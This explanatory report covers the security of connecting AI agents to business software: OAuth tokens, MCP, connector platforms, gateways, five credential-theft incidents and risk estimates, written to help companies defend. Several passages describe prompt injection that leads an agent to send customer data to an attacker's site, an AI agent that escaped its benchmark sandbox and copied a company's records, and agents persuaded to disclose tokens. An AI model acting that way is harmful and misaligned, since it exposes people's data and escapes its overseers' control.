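# Connecting AI agents to business software: the security of direct integrations and connector platforms

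## The routes from a language model to business software

An AI agent is a language model that chooses and calls software tools to carry out a task. Companies use agents to answer customers, update sales records and move money, and each of these jobs requires access to an application that holds the records or does the work. These applications accept only requests that carry a credential, so someone has to obtain one for the agent, store it, attach it to the agent's requests and cancel it when the job is over. A company can do all of this itself or leave part of it to the maker of its AI assistant or a firm that specialises in such connections. A request's route is the chain of systems it passes through between the model and the application.

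For example, a retailer with 40 support staff and 60,000 customer records might want an agent that reads support tickets, looks up customers, sends mail and issues refunds. The agent would need access to four applications: a help desk, a customer database, a mail service and a payments service. Suppose a customer writes that her kettle arrived broken and asks for her 35 euros back. The credential that lets the agent issue this refund can usually issue much larger ones.

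### From tool call to authenticated request

The model itself never contacts the payments service. The program that runs the model gives it the customer's ticket and a list of tools, with the name, description and accepted inputs of each. When the ticket calls for a refund, the model requests one by writing a short structured text, which does not itself move any money. The text contains the name of a tool, such as `issue_refund`, and its arguments, here an order number and an amount. In the format shown in *MCP connector*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation, it also includes an identifier and the name of the server that offers the tool.

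A program outside the model then reads the text, turns it into a request, attaches a credential and sends it. The application checks whether the credential is genuine, who it belongs to and whether it covers refunds, then carries out the request or refuses it. The program adds the application's response to the model's context under the same identifier, with a flag if there was an error, and the model then writes to the customer or calls another tool.

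The model does not need to see the credential, because it is added only after the model has finished its part. According to OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (2026), ChatGPT's connections never put credentials in prompts or other model inputs, which makes it harder for an attacker to trick the model into revealing them.

### Keys, tokens and consent

The simplest credential is an API key, a long string that an application issues to a program and that the program sends with every request. Anyone who has the key can use it, usually until somebody cancels it, and it often identifies a company rather than a person. Anthropic has a beta feature that lets an administrator enter one key for a whole organisation, and it tells developers that every member's requests then carry the same key, so the application cannot use it to tell who is calling. Okta's *Compare AI agent resource types* ranks API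 keys and passwords "low" for security and OAuth tokens "medium". Okta sells software for managing all of these, and the ranking is its own judgement, not a measurement.

OAuth is the standard by which a user or administrator lets one program act in another without sharing a password. Luo, Wang and colleagues, in *Back to the Future*, a presentation for the Black Hat security conference, set out the usual sequence:

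1. The program sends the user's browser to the application's authorization page.
2. The user approves the access there.
3. The application sends the browser back to the program with a code.
4. The program exchanges the code with the application for an access token.

The program presents the access token with each call, and the token normally expires after a short time. The application can also issue a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that the program exchanges for new access tokens so that the user does not have to consent again each time. Anthropic's assistant Claude, for instance, renews a token up to five minutes before it expires, or when a server rejects the old one. A stolen refresh token is more dangerous than a stolen access token because it may let the thief renew access for as long as the application accepts it. The first thing to find out about any route is therefore who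 stores the refresh token.

Each token also carries scopes, which are labels for the kinds of operation it permits. The application's maker defines them, and some are broad. For example, in OpenAI's published list for developers, its Outlook connector needs the scope `Mail.Read` to search and read messages, while its Gmail connector needs `gmail.modify` to do the same. Scopes rarely limit amounts, so one that lets the retailer's agent issue a small refund will typically let it issue a large one too.

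### MCP and prompt injection

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published in late 2024, is an open protocol that lets a model's host program find and call tools on a server. Before it, developers had to write a separate adapter for each pairing of assistant and application. A payments company can now run one MCP server with a refund tool that any assistant supporting the protocol can use. Anthropic's *What is MCP?* explains that sign-in happens once for the whole server rather than once per tool. If a server has one tool for looking up payments and another for refunding them, a single consent connects both, and the server has to impose any finer limit afterwards.

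MCP has an authorization specification, and Anthropic cites several firm rules from it, including a ban on access tokens in web addresses. But Anthropic also lists "no authentication" among the ways a server can admit Claude, so a working MCP connection may be unprotected. In *A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication*, Kumar, Wang and Manoharan (2026) go a little too far in arguing that MCP defines the format of a tool call but "says nothing binding about who may make it". They blame this gap for the disorder they describe in large companies, where some teams ran internal servers with no authentication, others shared one key among all callers, and a few built full OAuth.

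Using MCP does not determine the route either. The retailer's own code can use it, and so can an assistant's connector, a hired platform or a gateway in the retailer's data centre. If a supplier answers a security question with "we use MCP", the retailer still does not know who holds its tokens.

In a prompt injection, the model follows text in material the agent reads as if it were an instruction from its user. The retailer's agent reads email from strangers, so anyone with an email account can send it such text. In an example from OpenAI, a web page contains instructions to look up a customer and put her email address into a URL. When the agent fetches that URL, whoever runs the site receives the address, even though the customer-records tool is read-only. Hiding the token from the model doesn't prevent this attack, because the program attaches the token to whatever call the model makes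 and the attacker never needs to see it.

### One refund by four routes

In a direct integration, the company's own code calls the application's interface with credentials the company holds. The retailer's developers register a program with the payments service, obtain the tokens, keep them in their own database (the token store) and write the function behind `issue_refund`. When the model calls the tool, that function fetches a token, sends the refund and writes a line in the retailer's log. The company that runs the model sees the ticket and the payments service's response, since both pass through the model's context, but it never receives the token.

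OpenAI and Anthropic can also call an MCP server on the developer's behalf. The retailer's code names the server in its request to the model and passes along an access token, and the provider's computers then make the call. OpenAI does not store the token, so the developer has to send it with every request. Anthropic likewise expects the developer to run the OAuth sign-in and refresh the token. The retailer therefore keeps the refresh token, even though the provider's computers send the refund request. The provider may also keep data from these calls. OpenAI logs them for 30 days if the developer has storage switched on and has no zero-retention agreement, and Anthropic excludes the feature from its zero-retention agreements.

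Most office workers encounter agents through a model provider's connector, which the maker of the AI assistant runs to link it to another application. A support worker opens ChatGPT or Claude, clicks to connect the payments service, approves the access on the service's own screen and asks for the refund in the chat. The connection looks direct to her because she has dealt with two companies whose names she knows and has given her password only to the payments service. But the assistant's maker now holds her token. OpenAI encrypts and stores each user's access and refresh tokens, and uses the refresh token to obtain short-lived access tokens when a call needs one. Anthropic also encrypts the tokens for Claude's remote connectors, which it keeps in what it calls a token vault, and it logs the parameters and responses of tool calls. Claude's desktop extensions instead run on the user's own computer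 and keep their credentials there.

The same provider can store a customer's tokens for one product but not for another. OpenAI stores them for ChatGPT but not for calls through its developer interface. Anthropic stores them for Claude's connectors, leaves them to the developer in its Messages interface, and has each session draw credentials from a vault in its Managed Agents product. A reviewer has to read recent documentation for the exact product. OpenAI's whitepaper of June 2026 describes a mode that uses an administrator's privileged credential to copy company files into a search index at OpenAI, but a later help page, *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps*, states that administrator-managed sync is no longer available. OpenAI has also deprecated the built-in connectors of its developer interface for models released after 1 September 2026, and directs developers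 to MCP servers.

Connectors of this kind suit tasks with a user present better than unattended jobs, because Anthropic does not support the OAuth procedure that issues a token to a program acting without a user. If the retailer wanted Claude to process a queue of refunds overnight without acting for any user, it would need a fixed key or a different route.

A connector platform is a third-party service that stores credentials and makes application calls for the agents of many customers. Luo and colleagues describe how such platforms usually work. The retailer's code requests a new connection from the platform, identifying the application and the staff member and supplying the retailer's own API key for the platform. The platform returns a connection number and a link, which the staff member follows to give consent. The platform then keeps the token and ties it to that application, agent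 and user. The retailer stores only the connection number, which is not a secret.

Some platforms give the retailer's code an access token, and the code calls the payments service itself to refund the kettle. Others take the refund request from the retailer's code, attach the token and forward it, so the order, the amount and the reply all pass through the platform. A platform that only hands out tokens need not receive the customer's order. In both designs, the retailer must still protect its API key for the platform, because that key gives access to the connections of all the retailer's staff.

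Companies use connector platforms more for practical reasons than for security. Every application has its own sign-in procedure, rate limits and error messages, and its maker can change them at any time. Ory's *What Is AI Agent Integration and How to Choose the Right Approach* lists token refresh, rate limits, new interface versions and changes that break old code among the things a company must handle if it builds its own connections. Ory sells identity software and has an interest in making the task sound hard, but any developer of such integrations does have to handle these things. The work grows with the number of applications. The retailer's own developers may be able to manage four, but a software firm whose customers expect its agent to work with a hundred would need a team working almost entirely on integrations. A platform gives that firm ready-made connectors and a single interface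 to learn.

OpenAI nonetheless advises developers to choose an MCP server hosted by the application's maker, such as Stripe's own server for Stripe payments, over one hosted by a third party. It calls such third parties "aggregators" and urges extra care in checking how they use the data. The advice makes sense because each added company is another that can see the data or lose the token.

A self-hosted gateway is an intermediary that the company runs itself and that relays all its agents' calls to applications. Kumar and colleagues built one that sits in front of dozens of MCP servers. After an employee signs in once with her company account, the gateway obtains, stores and refreshes the token for the application. It gives her assistant only a session handle, a meaningless reference that the gateway matches to the token on each call, so the token never reaches the program she is using.

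For the refund, suppose the retailer uses a single service account with the payments service, an account that belongs to a program rather than a person. If the gateway attached that account's key to every request, anyone who could reach the refund tool could do anything the account can do. Security engineers call such a gateway a confused deputy, a program with legitimate authority that someone without that authority can get to act for them. Kumar and colleagues' gateway first identifies the employee from the session, then checks whether she may use the service account, and only then attaches the key. The log records both her name and the account's. The payments service still makes its own decision about the order, because the gateway decides only who may reach a tool and leaves decisions about individual records to the application.

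The people who built the system wrote this account, and it gives no figures for cost, outages or attacks. The gateway protects only the traffic sent through it, so they had to persuade every team to use it. They report that this organisational work was the hard part.

Companies can also chain these routes together. The retailer's staff might use ChatGPT as their assistant and reach the retailer's gateway through it. OpenAI supports this with a tunnel. A small program inside the retailer's network opens an outgoing connection to OpenAI and passes requests to the gateway, so the retailer doesn't have to expose the gateway to the internet. If staff sign in with OAuth, OpenAI would hold a token for the gateway, and the gateway would hold the token for the payments service. This layering can also happen without the retailer noticing. Luo and colleagues describe MCP servers that stand in front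 of many applications and keep the tokens for all of them. A worker who adds such a server to Claude sees one connector, but Anthropic holds one credential and the server's operator holds several more.

The application's maker sees the data and keeps its own log on every route. The routes differ in the following ways for a refund made under OAuth when an outside company runs the model.

| Route | Who sees the data | Who stores the refresh token | Who sends the request | Who writes the log |
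|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct integration | Retailer, model provider | Retailer | Retailer's code | Retailer |
| Direct integration in which the provider calls the MCP server | Retailer, model provider, host of the server | Retailer | Model provider | Model provider; retailer if its code does so |
| Model provider's connector | Retailer, model provider, host of any separate MCP server | Model provider | Model provider | Model provider |
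| Connector platform that hands out tokens | Retailer, model provider | Platform | Retailer's code | Retailer; the platform can record only requests for tokens |
| Connector platform that forwards calls | Retailer, model provider, platform | Platform | Platform | Platform; retailer if its code does so |
| Self-hosted gateway | Retailer, model provider | Retailer, in the gateway | Gateway | Retailer, in the gateway |

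### What the choice turns on

A company comparing these routes needs to know how exposed the credentials are, how much damage a thief could do with a stolen token, whether the company can trace each action to the person and the agent behind it, and how much the agent may do without someone's approval.

Exposure depends on how many credentials exist and how many companies hold them. If each of the retailer's 40 staff connects all four applications personally, somebody has to store 160 sets of tokens, compared with four credentials if the retailer shares one for each application. Four are easier to guard, but each is likely to give a thief more access than any one worker's token would.

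The damage from a stolen token depends mostly on what the token permits, whichever route is used. A token that can read the whole customer database exposes 60,000 records whether it leaks from the retailer's server or from a platform's. The route does affect how many other companies the same breach harms. A platform that stores tokens for thousands of companies is a more attractive target than one retailer's database, though its owner can also afford better security.

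A shared credential makes requests harder to trace. If 40 people use one key for the payments service, the service records them as a single caller, and only a log kept elsewhere on the route can show who asked for the kettle refund. Personal tokens identify the worker but don't show whether she or her agent made the request, because an ordinary OAuth token carries one identity, as Kumar and colleagues note. Their gateway uses an extension called token exchange to record both the worker and the agent.

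The settings that limit what an agent can do are in different places on different routes. In ChatGPT, OpenAI has three separate checks: the application's own permission, the list of actions an administrator has enabled, and the rule for when to ask the user. Even if the payments service allows refunds, the retailer's administrator can switch them off or require a worker to confirm each one. If the retailer's own code calls the payments service, the service's check is the only one until the retailer's developers write the other two.

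## Estimating the damage a stolen token can do

A thief with a stolen token can do everything the application permits with it until somebody cancels it. The retailer can estimate the damage in advance if it knows which tokens a thief could take from one place, which records each token can read or change, and how long each would keep working. Five incidents between August 2025 and October 2026 provide real values for these three factors. In four, attackers took tokens from an outside company that held them for its users. In the fifth, an intruder got into a tool that a company had built for its own sales staff.

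### Five incidents

Drift is Salesloft's chat application for sales teams. Its customers had connected it to Salesforce, which many companies use as their customer relationship management (CRM) system, a database of customers, deals and support cases. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) reported in a Google advisory, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, that an attacker used the tokens behind these connections from 8 August 2025 until at least 18 August. The attacker counted a victim's accounts, deals, users and support cases, then exported records, requesting up to 10,000 cases in a single query. The attacker then searched the exported text for passwords, Amazon cloud keys and tokens for the data service Snowflake. Larsen and colleagues think the main purpose was to collect such credentials. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens on 20 August.

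The usual count is over 700 victim organisations, though Google's advisory gives no total and doesn't explain how the attacker obtained the tokens or who first noticed. Salesloft at first indicated that only customers with a Salesforce connection were affected. On 28 August, Google confirmed that the attacker had also used Drift's email tokens to get into a very small number of Google Workspace mailboxes, and told customers to treat every token connected to Drift as potentially compromised. A customer who relied on Salesloft's first statement could have left its other tokens active for eight days after the Salesforce tokens stopped working.

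Klue sells software that collects intelligence about competitors for sales teams. The attack on it in June 2026 followed the same pattern as the one on Drift but seems to have come from a new group, according to SecurityWeek (2026). The best account is Klue's *CrowdStrike Investigation Summary* (2026), which gives the findings of the security firm Klue hired. On 11 June, the attacker used a GitHub personal access token, a credential that lets a developer's programs read and change source code, to add code to Klue's integration service. The added code collected customers' access and refresh tokens. Salesforce noticed suspicious activity coming from Klue and warned the company on 12 June. Klue shut down the affected service and replaced its credentials that morning.

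Other accounts of the Klue breach differ in the details. Huntress, a security firm that lost data in the attack, traced the entry to a disused credential that Klue had made for a prototype and never cancelled, as reported in *Klue Confirms Breach Exposed CRM Data Across Integrations* (Millward, 2026). That fits CrowdStrike's finding if the credential was the GitHub token, but CrowdStrike could not establish how the attacker first got the token. *Cybersecurity Alert* (2026), from FINRA, the body that oversees American brokerages, credits Klue with detecting the breach, whereas Klue credits Salesforce.

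FINRA lists nine platforms for which Klue held tokens, including Salesforce, HubSpot, SharePoint, Google Drive and Slack. The attacker took business contacts, price quotes and sales communications from Huntress's Salesforce data, but Huntress found no theft of passwords or payment data. Huntress staff began receiving extortion emails on 16 June, four days after Klue had cut off the attacker's access.

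The third incident began with Context.ai's office suite for individual consumers, in which AI agents could act in users' other applications. Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026) traces the attack to malware on a Context.ai employee's computer in about February 2026. In March, the attacker entered the company's Amazon cloud environment. Context.ai detected the intrusion and closed the environment, but this did not disable any OAuth tokens the attacker had already copied. According to its *Security Update* (2026), the company learned only in April that the attacker had probably taken users' tokens.

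One of those tokens belonged to an employee of Vercel, a company that hosts websites and applications. Vercel had no contract with Context.ai, but the employee had signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. Vercel's settings let that grant take effect in its corporate Google Workspace. According to Vercel (2026), the attacker took over the employee's Google account, used it to enter the employee's Vercel account, and moved from there into internal systems. Those systems held customers' environment variables, the settings a program reads when it runs, which often include API keys and database passwords.

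Vercel's customers could mark a variable as "sensitive", and the attacker read only variables without that mark. Vercel's chief executive, quoted in Help Net Security's *Vercel breached via compromised third-party AI tool*, says the company encrypts all variables, and according to Vercel's own account, the attacker decrypted the ones they read. The encryption did not protect them because the attacker had reached systems that could undo it. According to Trend Micro's analysis, however, the unmarked variables were stored without encryption. Vercel does not give the number of affected customers. Trend Micro estimates that a single project commonly has 10 to 30 such variables, so a customer with 50 projects could have 500 to 1,500.

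Of these companies, only Composio is a connector platform for agents. Composio (2026) reported that on 21 May an attacker tried many combinations of exploits, with patterns generated by a language model, until one worked against an internal AI agent. This agent monitored Composio's infrastructure and reported connector failures. The attacker used it to reach the systems that repair connectors automatically, then registered malicious tool definitions in the sandbox where Composio executes tool calls, and ran their own code there. A platform that forwards calls needs the token when it executes them, so code running at that point is well placed to collect tokens.

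Composio begins its account of the breach with the monitoring agent, but Kapoor (2026), writing for a security vendor in *The Composio Breach*, claims that one stolen Gmail token gave the attacker access to everything else. Composio does report, in a separate notice, that the attacker took Gmail tokens from some of its employees and used them to get into auxiliary systems that sign people in through an emailed link. Composio's account deserves more weight because the company had the logs, although it wrote the bulletin while its investigation was still open.

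The attacker took 5,001 GitHub connections, 12 Gmail connections and one to five connections for each of about two dozen other applications, some of them Composio's own test accounts. Composio puts the total at about 0.3% of its active connections, which implies that it held roughly 1.7 million. *Packaged proof*, a Composio marketing page, claims "1M+ connected accounts", which is consistent with that estimate. The attacker also "likely had access to" a cache containing 5,241 of the API keys that customers use to access the platform.

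Kapoor adds the two figures to get 10,242 "doors", but they count different things. A GitHub connection belongs to one user, while a customer's API key for a platform can give access to the connections of all that customer's users. Composio also confirmed that the connections were stolen, but did not confirm that the keys were. The sum could therefore overstate the number of stolen credentials and understate the number of accounts within reach. Many of the people exposed had never dealt with Composio directly. For example, the agent service Hyperagent used Composio for its own users' connections, and Hyperagent's *Composio Security Incident* (2026) tells those users how to protect their accounts.

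Only the incident at WorkOS, which sells sign-in software, involved a system that the company ran for itself. Its sales staff used an internal tool that combined data from the CRM, the support system and customer conversations in Slack. According to WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026), anyone on the internet could reach the tool's interface, which accepted a predictable credential meant for developers' own machines and did not limit the rate of requests. An outsider first got in on 25 October 2026 and copied records in bulk on 30 October. An employee noticed heavy use of a connected system only after the copying had ended.

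The outsider was an AI agent that had escaped its test environment while a security researcher was running it in a cybersecurity benchmark. The researcher came forward and told WorkOS that the data had been deleted and never shared. The agent didn't need to steal the CRM token, because the tool attached its own credentials to any request it accepted. This is another example of the confused deputy problem, so an estimate has to cover everyone who can call an integration as well as everyone who could copy its tokens.

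| Incident | Way in | Tokens held | What the attacker reached | Duration | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift, August 2025 | Not in Google's advisory | Customers' tokens for Salesforce, email and other applications | Salesforce records, by the usual count at over 700 organisations; a few mailboxes | 12 days from first theft to revocation | Not in Google's advisory |
| Context.ai and Vercel, February to April 2026 | Malware on an employee's computer | Tokens of Context.ai's consumer users | A Vercel employee's Google account, then keys and settings of some Vercel customers | About two months from infection to disclosure | Context.ai saw the intrusion, but learned of the token theft through Vercel |
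| Composio, May 2026 | Internal monitoring agent | Roughly 1.7 million connections | 5,001 GitHub connections and about 40 others; probably 5,241 API keys | About 8 hours of suspect GitHub activity | Not in Composio's bulletin |
| Klue, June 2026 | GitHub token, probably from an old prototype | Customers' tokens for at least nine platforms | Sales records | About a day | Salesforce |
| WorkOS, October 2026 | Public interface with a predictable credential | WorkOS's own credentials for its CRM, support and messaging systems | Contacts, account histories, excerpts of conversations | Five days | An employee |

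### Listing what a thief could reach

An attacker who breaks into a token store can usually try everything in it, so the estimate should start with the store rather than the application. The retailer would list each place that holds tokens and the tokens in it, including those for pilots and products that nobody uses any more. Such a list would have included Klue's old credential.

The list should also include any system that someone could use to get into the token store. At Klue this was the source code, because anyone who could change it could make it send tokens elsewhere. At Composio it was a monitoring agent whose job had nothing to do with customers' data. For the retailer, these systems would be its developers' GitHub accounts, the software that installs new versions of its code, and any support tool with access to the production database.

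Some token stores belong to companies that the retailer has never heard of. Vercel's security team could not have found Context.ai on a list of suppliers, because an employee had made the connection alone. Such connections appear in the application's own list of connected programs. Vercel published the identifier of Context.ai's program and advised every Google Workspace administrator to search their list for it.

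For each token, the retailer then notes what its holder could read and change. If the tokens for its four applications carry broad scopes, the entries might look like this.

| Token | What a thief could read | What a thief could change | What it could lead to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help desk | All support tickets | Replies to customers | Passwords and keys that people have typed into tickets |
| Customer database | 60,000 customer records | The same records | Convincing fraud against customers |
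| Mail | The support mailbox | Mail sent in the retailer's name | Other accounts, through password resets and sign-in links |
| Payments | Orders and payments | Refunds | Direct financial loss |

The last column is easy to leave out. The Drift attacker wanted support cases for the credentials in them, so a token that could only read cases could still lead to a company's cloud account. A retailer can check for this risk by searching its own support tickets for passwords and keys. Larsen and colleagues gave Drift's customers the same advice and listed search terms to use.

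The number of tokens is a poor measure of damage. If 40 support workers each have a token that can read the whole customer database, a thief who steals all 40 gets the same 60,000 records as a thief who steals one. On GitHub, however, each additional token can expose several more repositories. Help Net Security's *Check your GitHub repos* (2026) reports that in a November 2026 campaign, an attacker used 4,837 stolen accounts to open change requests in 61,764 repositories, or nearly 13 per account. About one in six of those requests went to repositories that the account holder could write to but did not own. If Composio's 5,001 GitHub tokens had the same reach, they would have given access to about 64,000 repositories, though their scopes may have been narrower.

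The damage a thief could do by changing data should be estimated separately from the damage of reading it. Suppose the payments service allows refunds on the retailer's last 2,000 orders, and the average order is worth 35 euros. A thief with the payments token could refund all of them, a total of 70,000 euros. Payments services normally return money to the card that paid, so the thief might gain nothing, but the retailer would still have to recover the money from 2,000 customers.

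### How quickly a thief can copy the records

The last quantity is the time until revocation, measured from the theft until the application stops accepting the token. Most of it usually passes before anyone notices the theft. Klue cancelled credentials within hours of Salesforce's warning, and WorkOS closed its tool on the day an employee noticed the traffic, but the WorkOS intruder had already had access for five days.

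Even a short delay can give a thief enough time to copy the whole customer database. Suppose the database returns 2,000 records per request. Copying all 60,000 records then takes 30 requests, or half a minute at one request a second. An access token that expires after an hour would last 120 times as long as the thief needs.

The Klue thefts lasted far longer than that. The security firm ReliaQuest saw scripts query Salesforce for roughly 24 hours, according to Particle.news' *Icarus Extortion Group Used Klue OAuth Breach to Steal Salesforce CRM Data*. At one request a minute, a script could make 1,440 requests in that time and copy 2.88 million records, 48 times the number in the retailer's database. Klue's same-morning response was fast for these incidents, but a customer of the retailer's size could have had its whole database copied before Klue received the warning.

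Attackers also no longer need much time to prepare. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can revoke* (2026) describes an intrusion that Microsoft disclosed in November 2026. Within five minutes, an AI agent searched public code on GitHub, found a leaked secret, signed in with it and began pulling data from a store of cloud credentials. When some of its requests failed because they used the wrong version of the interface, the agent corrected them in about 28 seconds. This is a single case, and the article promotes the products of a company that detects leaked secrets, but the timings come from Microsoft's investigation.

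Revoking a token after an hour rather than a week makes little difference to what an attacker can read. Faster revocation helps more against harm that builds up over time, such as refunds, fraudulent mail and movement into other accounts, but it can come too late for that as well. In the GitHub campaign of November 2026, the attacker created new cloud keys and added sign-in credentials that still worked after the victims had replaced every stolen secret.

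Limiting how fast the agent's token can read customer records would give the retailer time to notice a theft. At 100 records a minute, copying 60,000 would take ten hours. At 10 a minute, which might still be enough for an agent that answers one ticket at a time, it would take a little over four days. A thief who had about a day, as in the Klue breach, would then get less than a quarter of the database. WorkOS, which took five days to notice its intruder, would still have been too slow, but a thief who reads at the maximum rate for four days is also easier to spot. The limit has to be in the application or another system that the thief can't avoid, because someone who has copied a token can ignore limits in the retailer's own code.

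### One store or several

A platform puts many tokens behind one set of defences, while separate integrations spread them out. The calculation below compares the risks of the two arrangements for three of the retailer's applications (the help desk, the customer database and the mail service). Each place that stores the retailer's tokens is assumed to have a 2% chance of compromise in a year. Nobody has measured this probability, and the others in the calculation are also assumptions.

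If the retailer builds three direct integrations with nothing in common, the chance of at least one breach in a year is 1 − 0.98³, or 5.9%. The average number of applications exposed is 3 × 0.02 = 0.06 a year, or about one every 17 years. If a single platform holds all three tokens, the chance of a breach is 2%, but each breach exposes three applications, so the average is again 0.06.

The averages are the same because the platform has a third as many breaches on average and each is three times as large. But the chance of losing everything in one year is 2,500 times as high with the platform. It is 2%, compared with 0.02³, or eight in a million, for three independent integrations.

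Which of these is worse depends on the retailer's costs. Every breach has some fixed costs, such as investigators and lawyers. If these come to 50,000 euros, they average 3,000 euros a year for the three integrations and 1,000 for the platform. But a thief with customers' names, their complaints and the retailer's own mailbox can defraud them far more convincingly than a thief with only one of the three. A company that could survive any single loss but not all of them together has good reason to keep the tokens apart.

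This result assumes that the integrations fail independently, which is rarely true in a real company. The retailer's developers would probably keep all three tokens in one database, run the code in one cloud account and install it from one GitHub organisation. Suppose that each integration has a 1% chance of failing by itself, and that there is a further 1% chance of a failure in the shared systems that exposes all three. Each application still has about a 2% chance of exposure, and the average number exposed is still 0.06, but the chance of losing all three rises from eight in a million to 1%, which removes most of the benefit of dispersal. In WorkOS's sales tool, for example, one weak interface gave access to data from several systems.

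Mail access weakens dispersal further. The Vercel attacker used an employee's Google account to get into the employee's Vercel account, and the Composio attacker used Gmail tokens to collect sign-in links. Suppose the retailer's three integrations are otherwise independent, but a thief with the mail token can always get into the other two applications. The mail integration has a 2% chance of failing in a year and exposes all three applications when it does, which adds 0.06 to the average number exposed. In the remaining 98% of cases, the other two integrations add 0.98 × 0.04, or 0.039. The total is 0.10 applications a year, which is worse than the platform, and the chance of losing all three is now as high as the platform's. This assumption is pessimistic, because a mailbox used only for support may not be able to reset anyone's password. The retailer can find out by checking which accounts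 use that address for recovery.

A platform's yearly chance of compromise would also differ from the retailer's 2%. If its greater appeal to attackers raised that chance to 6%, the average number of exposed applications would triple to 0.18. If its larger security staff lowered the chance to 0.5%, the average would fall to 0.015. Under the simple assumptions, the platform exposes fewer applications on average whenever it is less likely to be compromised than a single one of the retailer's integrations.

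| Arrangement, with assumed yearly probabilities | Chance of at least one breach | Average applications exposed per year | Chance of losing all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three independent integrations, 2% each | 5.9% | 0.06 | 0.0008% |
| Three integrations, 1% each, plus 1% for shared systems | 3.9% | 0.06 | 1% |
| Three integrations, 2% each, where mail opens the other two | 5.9% | 0.10 | 2% |
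| One platform, 2% | 2% | 0.06 | 2% |
| One platform that attracts more attacks, 6% | 6% | 0.18 | 6% |
| One platform with better defences, 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.015 | 0.5% |

The platform rows assume that a breach exposes every token, but Composio's breach did not. If a breach exposes a share *s* of the connections, a customer's average loss is the probability of a platform breach multiplied by *s* and by the number of applications. At Composio, *s* was 0.003 across the platform. Over 99% of the stolen connections were for GitHub, so a customer who had connected GitHub ran a much higher risk than one who had connected only a calendar. In the Drift case, customers had to assume that *s* was 1. A platform's design affects *s*. O'Leary (2026) writes in *Two questions every security review asks us* that Composio now encrypts each customer project's tokens under a separate key. This should keep *s*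 low if only one key leaks.

Even a small theft can cause total disruption. Composio deleted every API key that customers had created before 23 May, so companies that had lost nothing still had to install new keys before their agents would work again. For the retailer, "all lost together" may describe the outage more accurately than the theft.

### Which route suffers more breaches

A security vendor has claimed that Drift's reach was ten times that of a direct breach, but the ratio depends on what is counted. A breach of a single company's own integration reaches one organisation, which makes the ratio over 700. The ratio is ten only if Drift is compared with a campaign of direct attacks that hit about 70 organisations, and it then depends on how many targets those attackers chose. If one counts the records each victim lost, there may be no difference, because that number depends on the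 token's scopes and not on where the thief found it. The claim describes the harm to all of Drift's customers together, which matters to a regulator or an insurer but doesn't help one customer work out its own risk.

The retailer also can't learn much from the fact that four of the five incidents began at an outside company. A firm that loses other companies' tokens has to warn those companies, and some will publish their own notices. Huntress, Recorded Future, Tanium and Jamf all disclosed that the Klue breach had affected them, so one event produced many reports. A company that leaks its own token may never find out, and if it does, it may be able to cancel the token without telling anyone. WorkOS published its account because the data concerned its customers.

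Many companies and developers leak their own credentials. Cybernews' *Public GitHub code reveals a major issue* reports that Truffle Security searched 224.6 million public repositories and found 543,699 credentials that still worked, half of which had been exposed for more than two years. They included over 64,000 database login strings. ITPro's *GitHub is awash with leaked AI company secrets* (2025) reports that the security firm Wiz studied 50 leading AI companies and found confirmed leaks at 65% of them.

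Coding agents can also leak secrets. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks permission before it runs a command. If the developer chooses not to be asked again, it saves the command to a file, including any password in the command. According to Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners’ secrets on GitHub*, the security firm Apiiro found 2,539 secrets in public copies of these files. Most belonged to individual developers, but the leaks affected 63 organisations.

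Attackers can find such leaks easily. Researchers at GitGuardian, which sells tools for detecting leaked secrets, hid nine credentials in a simulated repository and tested an AI agent on it without giving it a special scanner. Help Net Security reports that the agent found eight of the nine in every run in which it investigated, including a key that a developer had deleted in the next revision. The model declined to use the credentials it found.

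These figures count leaks, and nobody knows how many of those led to a theft. Not all of them are evidence against direct integrations, since platform staff leak credentials too, and attackers got into Klue with a GitHub token. Comparing the routes would require the number of breaches on each, including unannounced ones, and the number of companies that use each.

Even if every breach of a connector platform were reported, there would be too few to establish a rate. Suppose that 20 such platforms had each operated for two years and that Composio's was the only breach among them. The observed rate would be one in 40 platform-years, or 2.5% a year. But with only one event, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.06% to 14% a year. Every probability assumed for a platform in the table lies within that range.

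## Choosing who holds the credentials and protecting the store

The retailer can compare the security of keeping its tokens in its own database or in a platform's by working out which programs and people could read a token at each point between storage and use. Breach statistics cannot show which would be safer for its tokens. In a direct integration, the retailer's own developers determine which programs and people have this access, often by accident.

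### Where a direct integration leaks secrets

Suppose a developer pastes the payments key into the agent's instructions so that the model can write complete requests to the payments service. The retailer's program then sends the key to the model provider along with every ticket, and any customer can ask the model by email to repeat it. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) describes how copies of such a key end up in the conversation history, execution logs, the agent's long-term memory, error messages and any code the model writes. The retailer could never be sure of deleting every copy, so it would have to cancel the key. A password spreads in the same way when a support worker pastes it into the chat.

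A more careful developer puts the key in an environment variable, where the model does not see it. This is enough if the agent has only four fixed tools, because someone who controls the model's output can make it call those tools but can't make it read the variables they use. But if the agent can run commands on the same machine, an attacker can inject an instruction to print all its environment variables.

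Configuration files have the same weakness, and other programs can often read them too. According to Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025), many MCP tools, including official servers for GitLab, Postgres and Google Maps, kept long-term API keys unencrypted in files on the user's computer, often with permissions that let every account on the machine read them. Once a model can open such files, relying on it not to reveal the secrets is a weak defence. IT Brew's *How Okta exposed open source AI agents’ security flaws* describes a test in which Okta's staff persuaded an agent with access to a computer's stored secrets to disclose a token.

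Keys can also leak through generated code and logs, which are easier to overlook. An agent that writes a script to export last month's refunds may copy the key into it, and a developer may then save the script to a shared repository. A program that logs failed requests in full also logs the header that carried the key. Kenney and colleagues advise developers to strip authorization headers, cookies and signed web addresses from logs.

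### Adding the credential after the agent's request

Credential injection closes most of these leaks at once. The agent names a connector, which here means a stored record of one application's address and credential, and a separate component adds the secret to the outgoing request. For the kettle refund it would work like this:

1. The agent's program sends a request that names the payments connector, the order and the amount, but contains no key.
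2. The injecting component checks which agent is calling and whether the destination matches the address stored for that connector.
3. The component fetches the payments key, adds it to the request and sends the request on.
4. The component passes the reply back to the agent, after removing any copy of the key.
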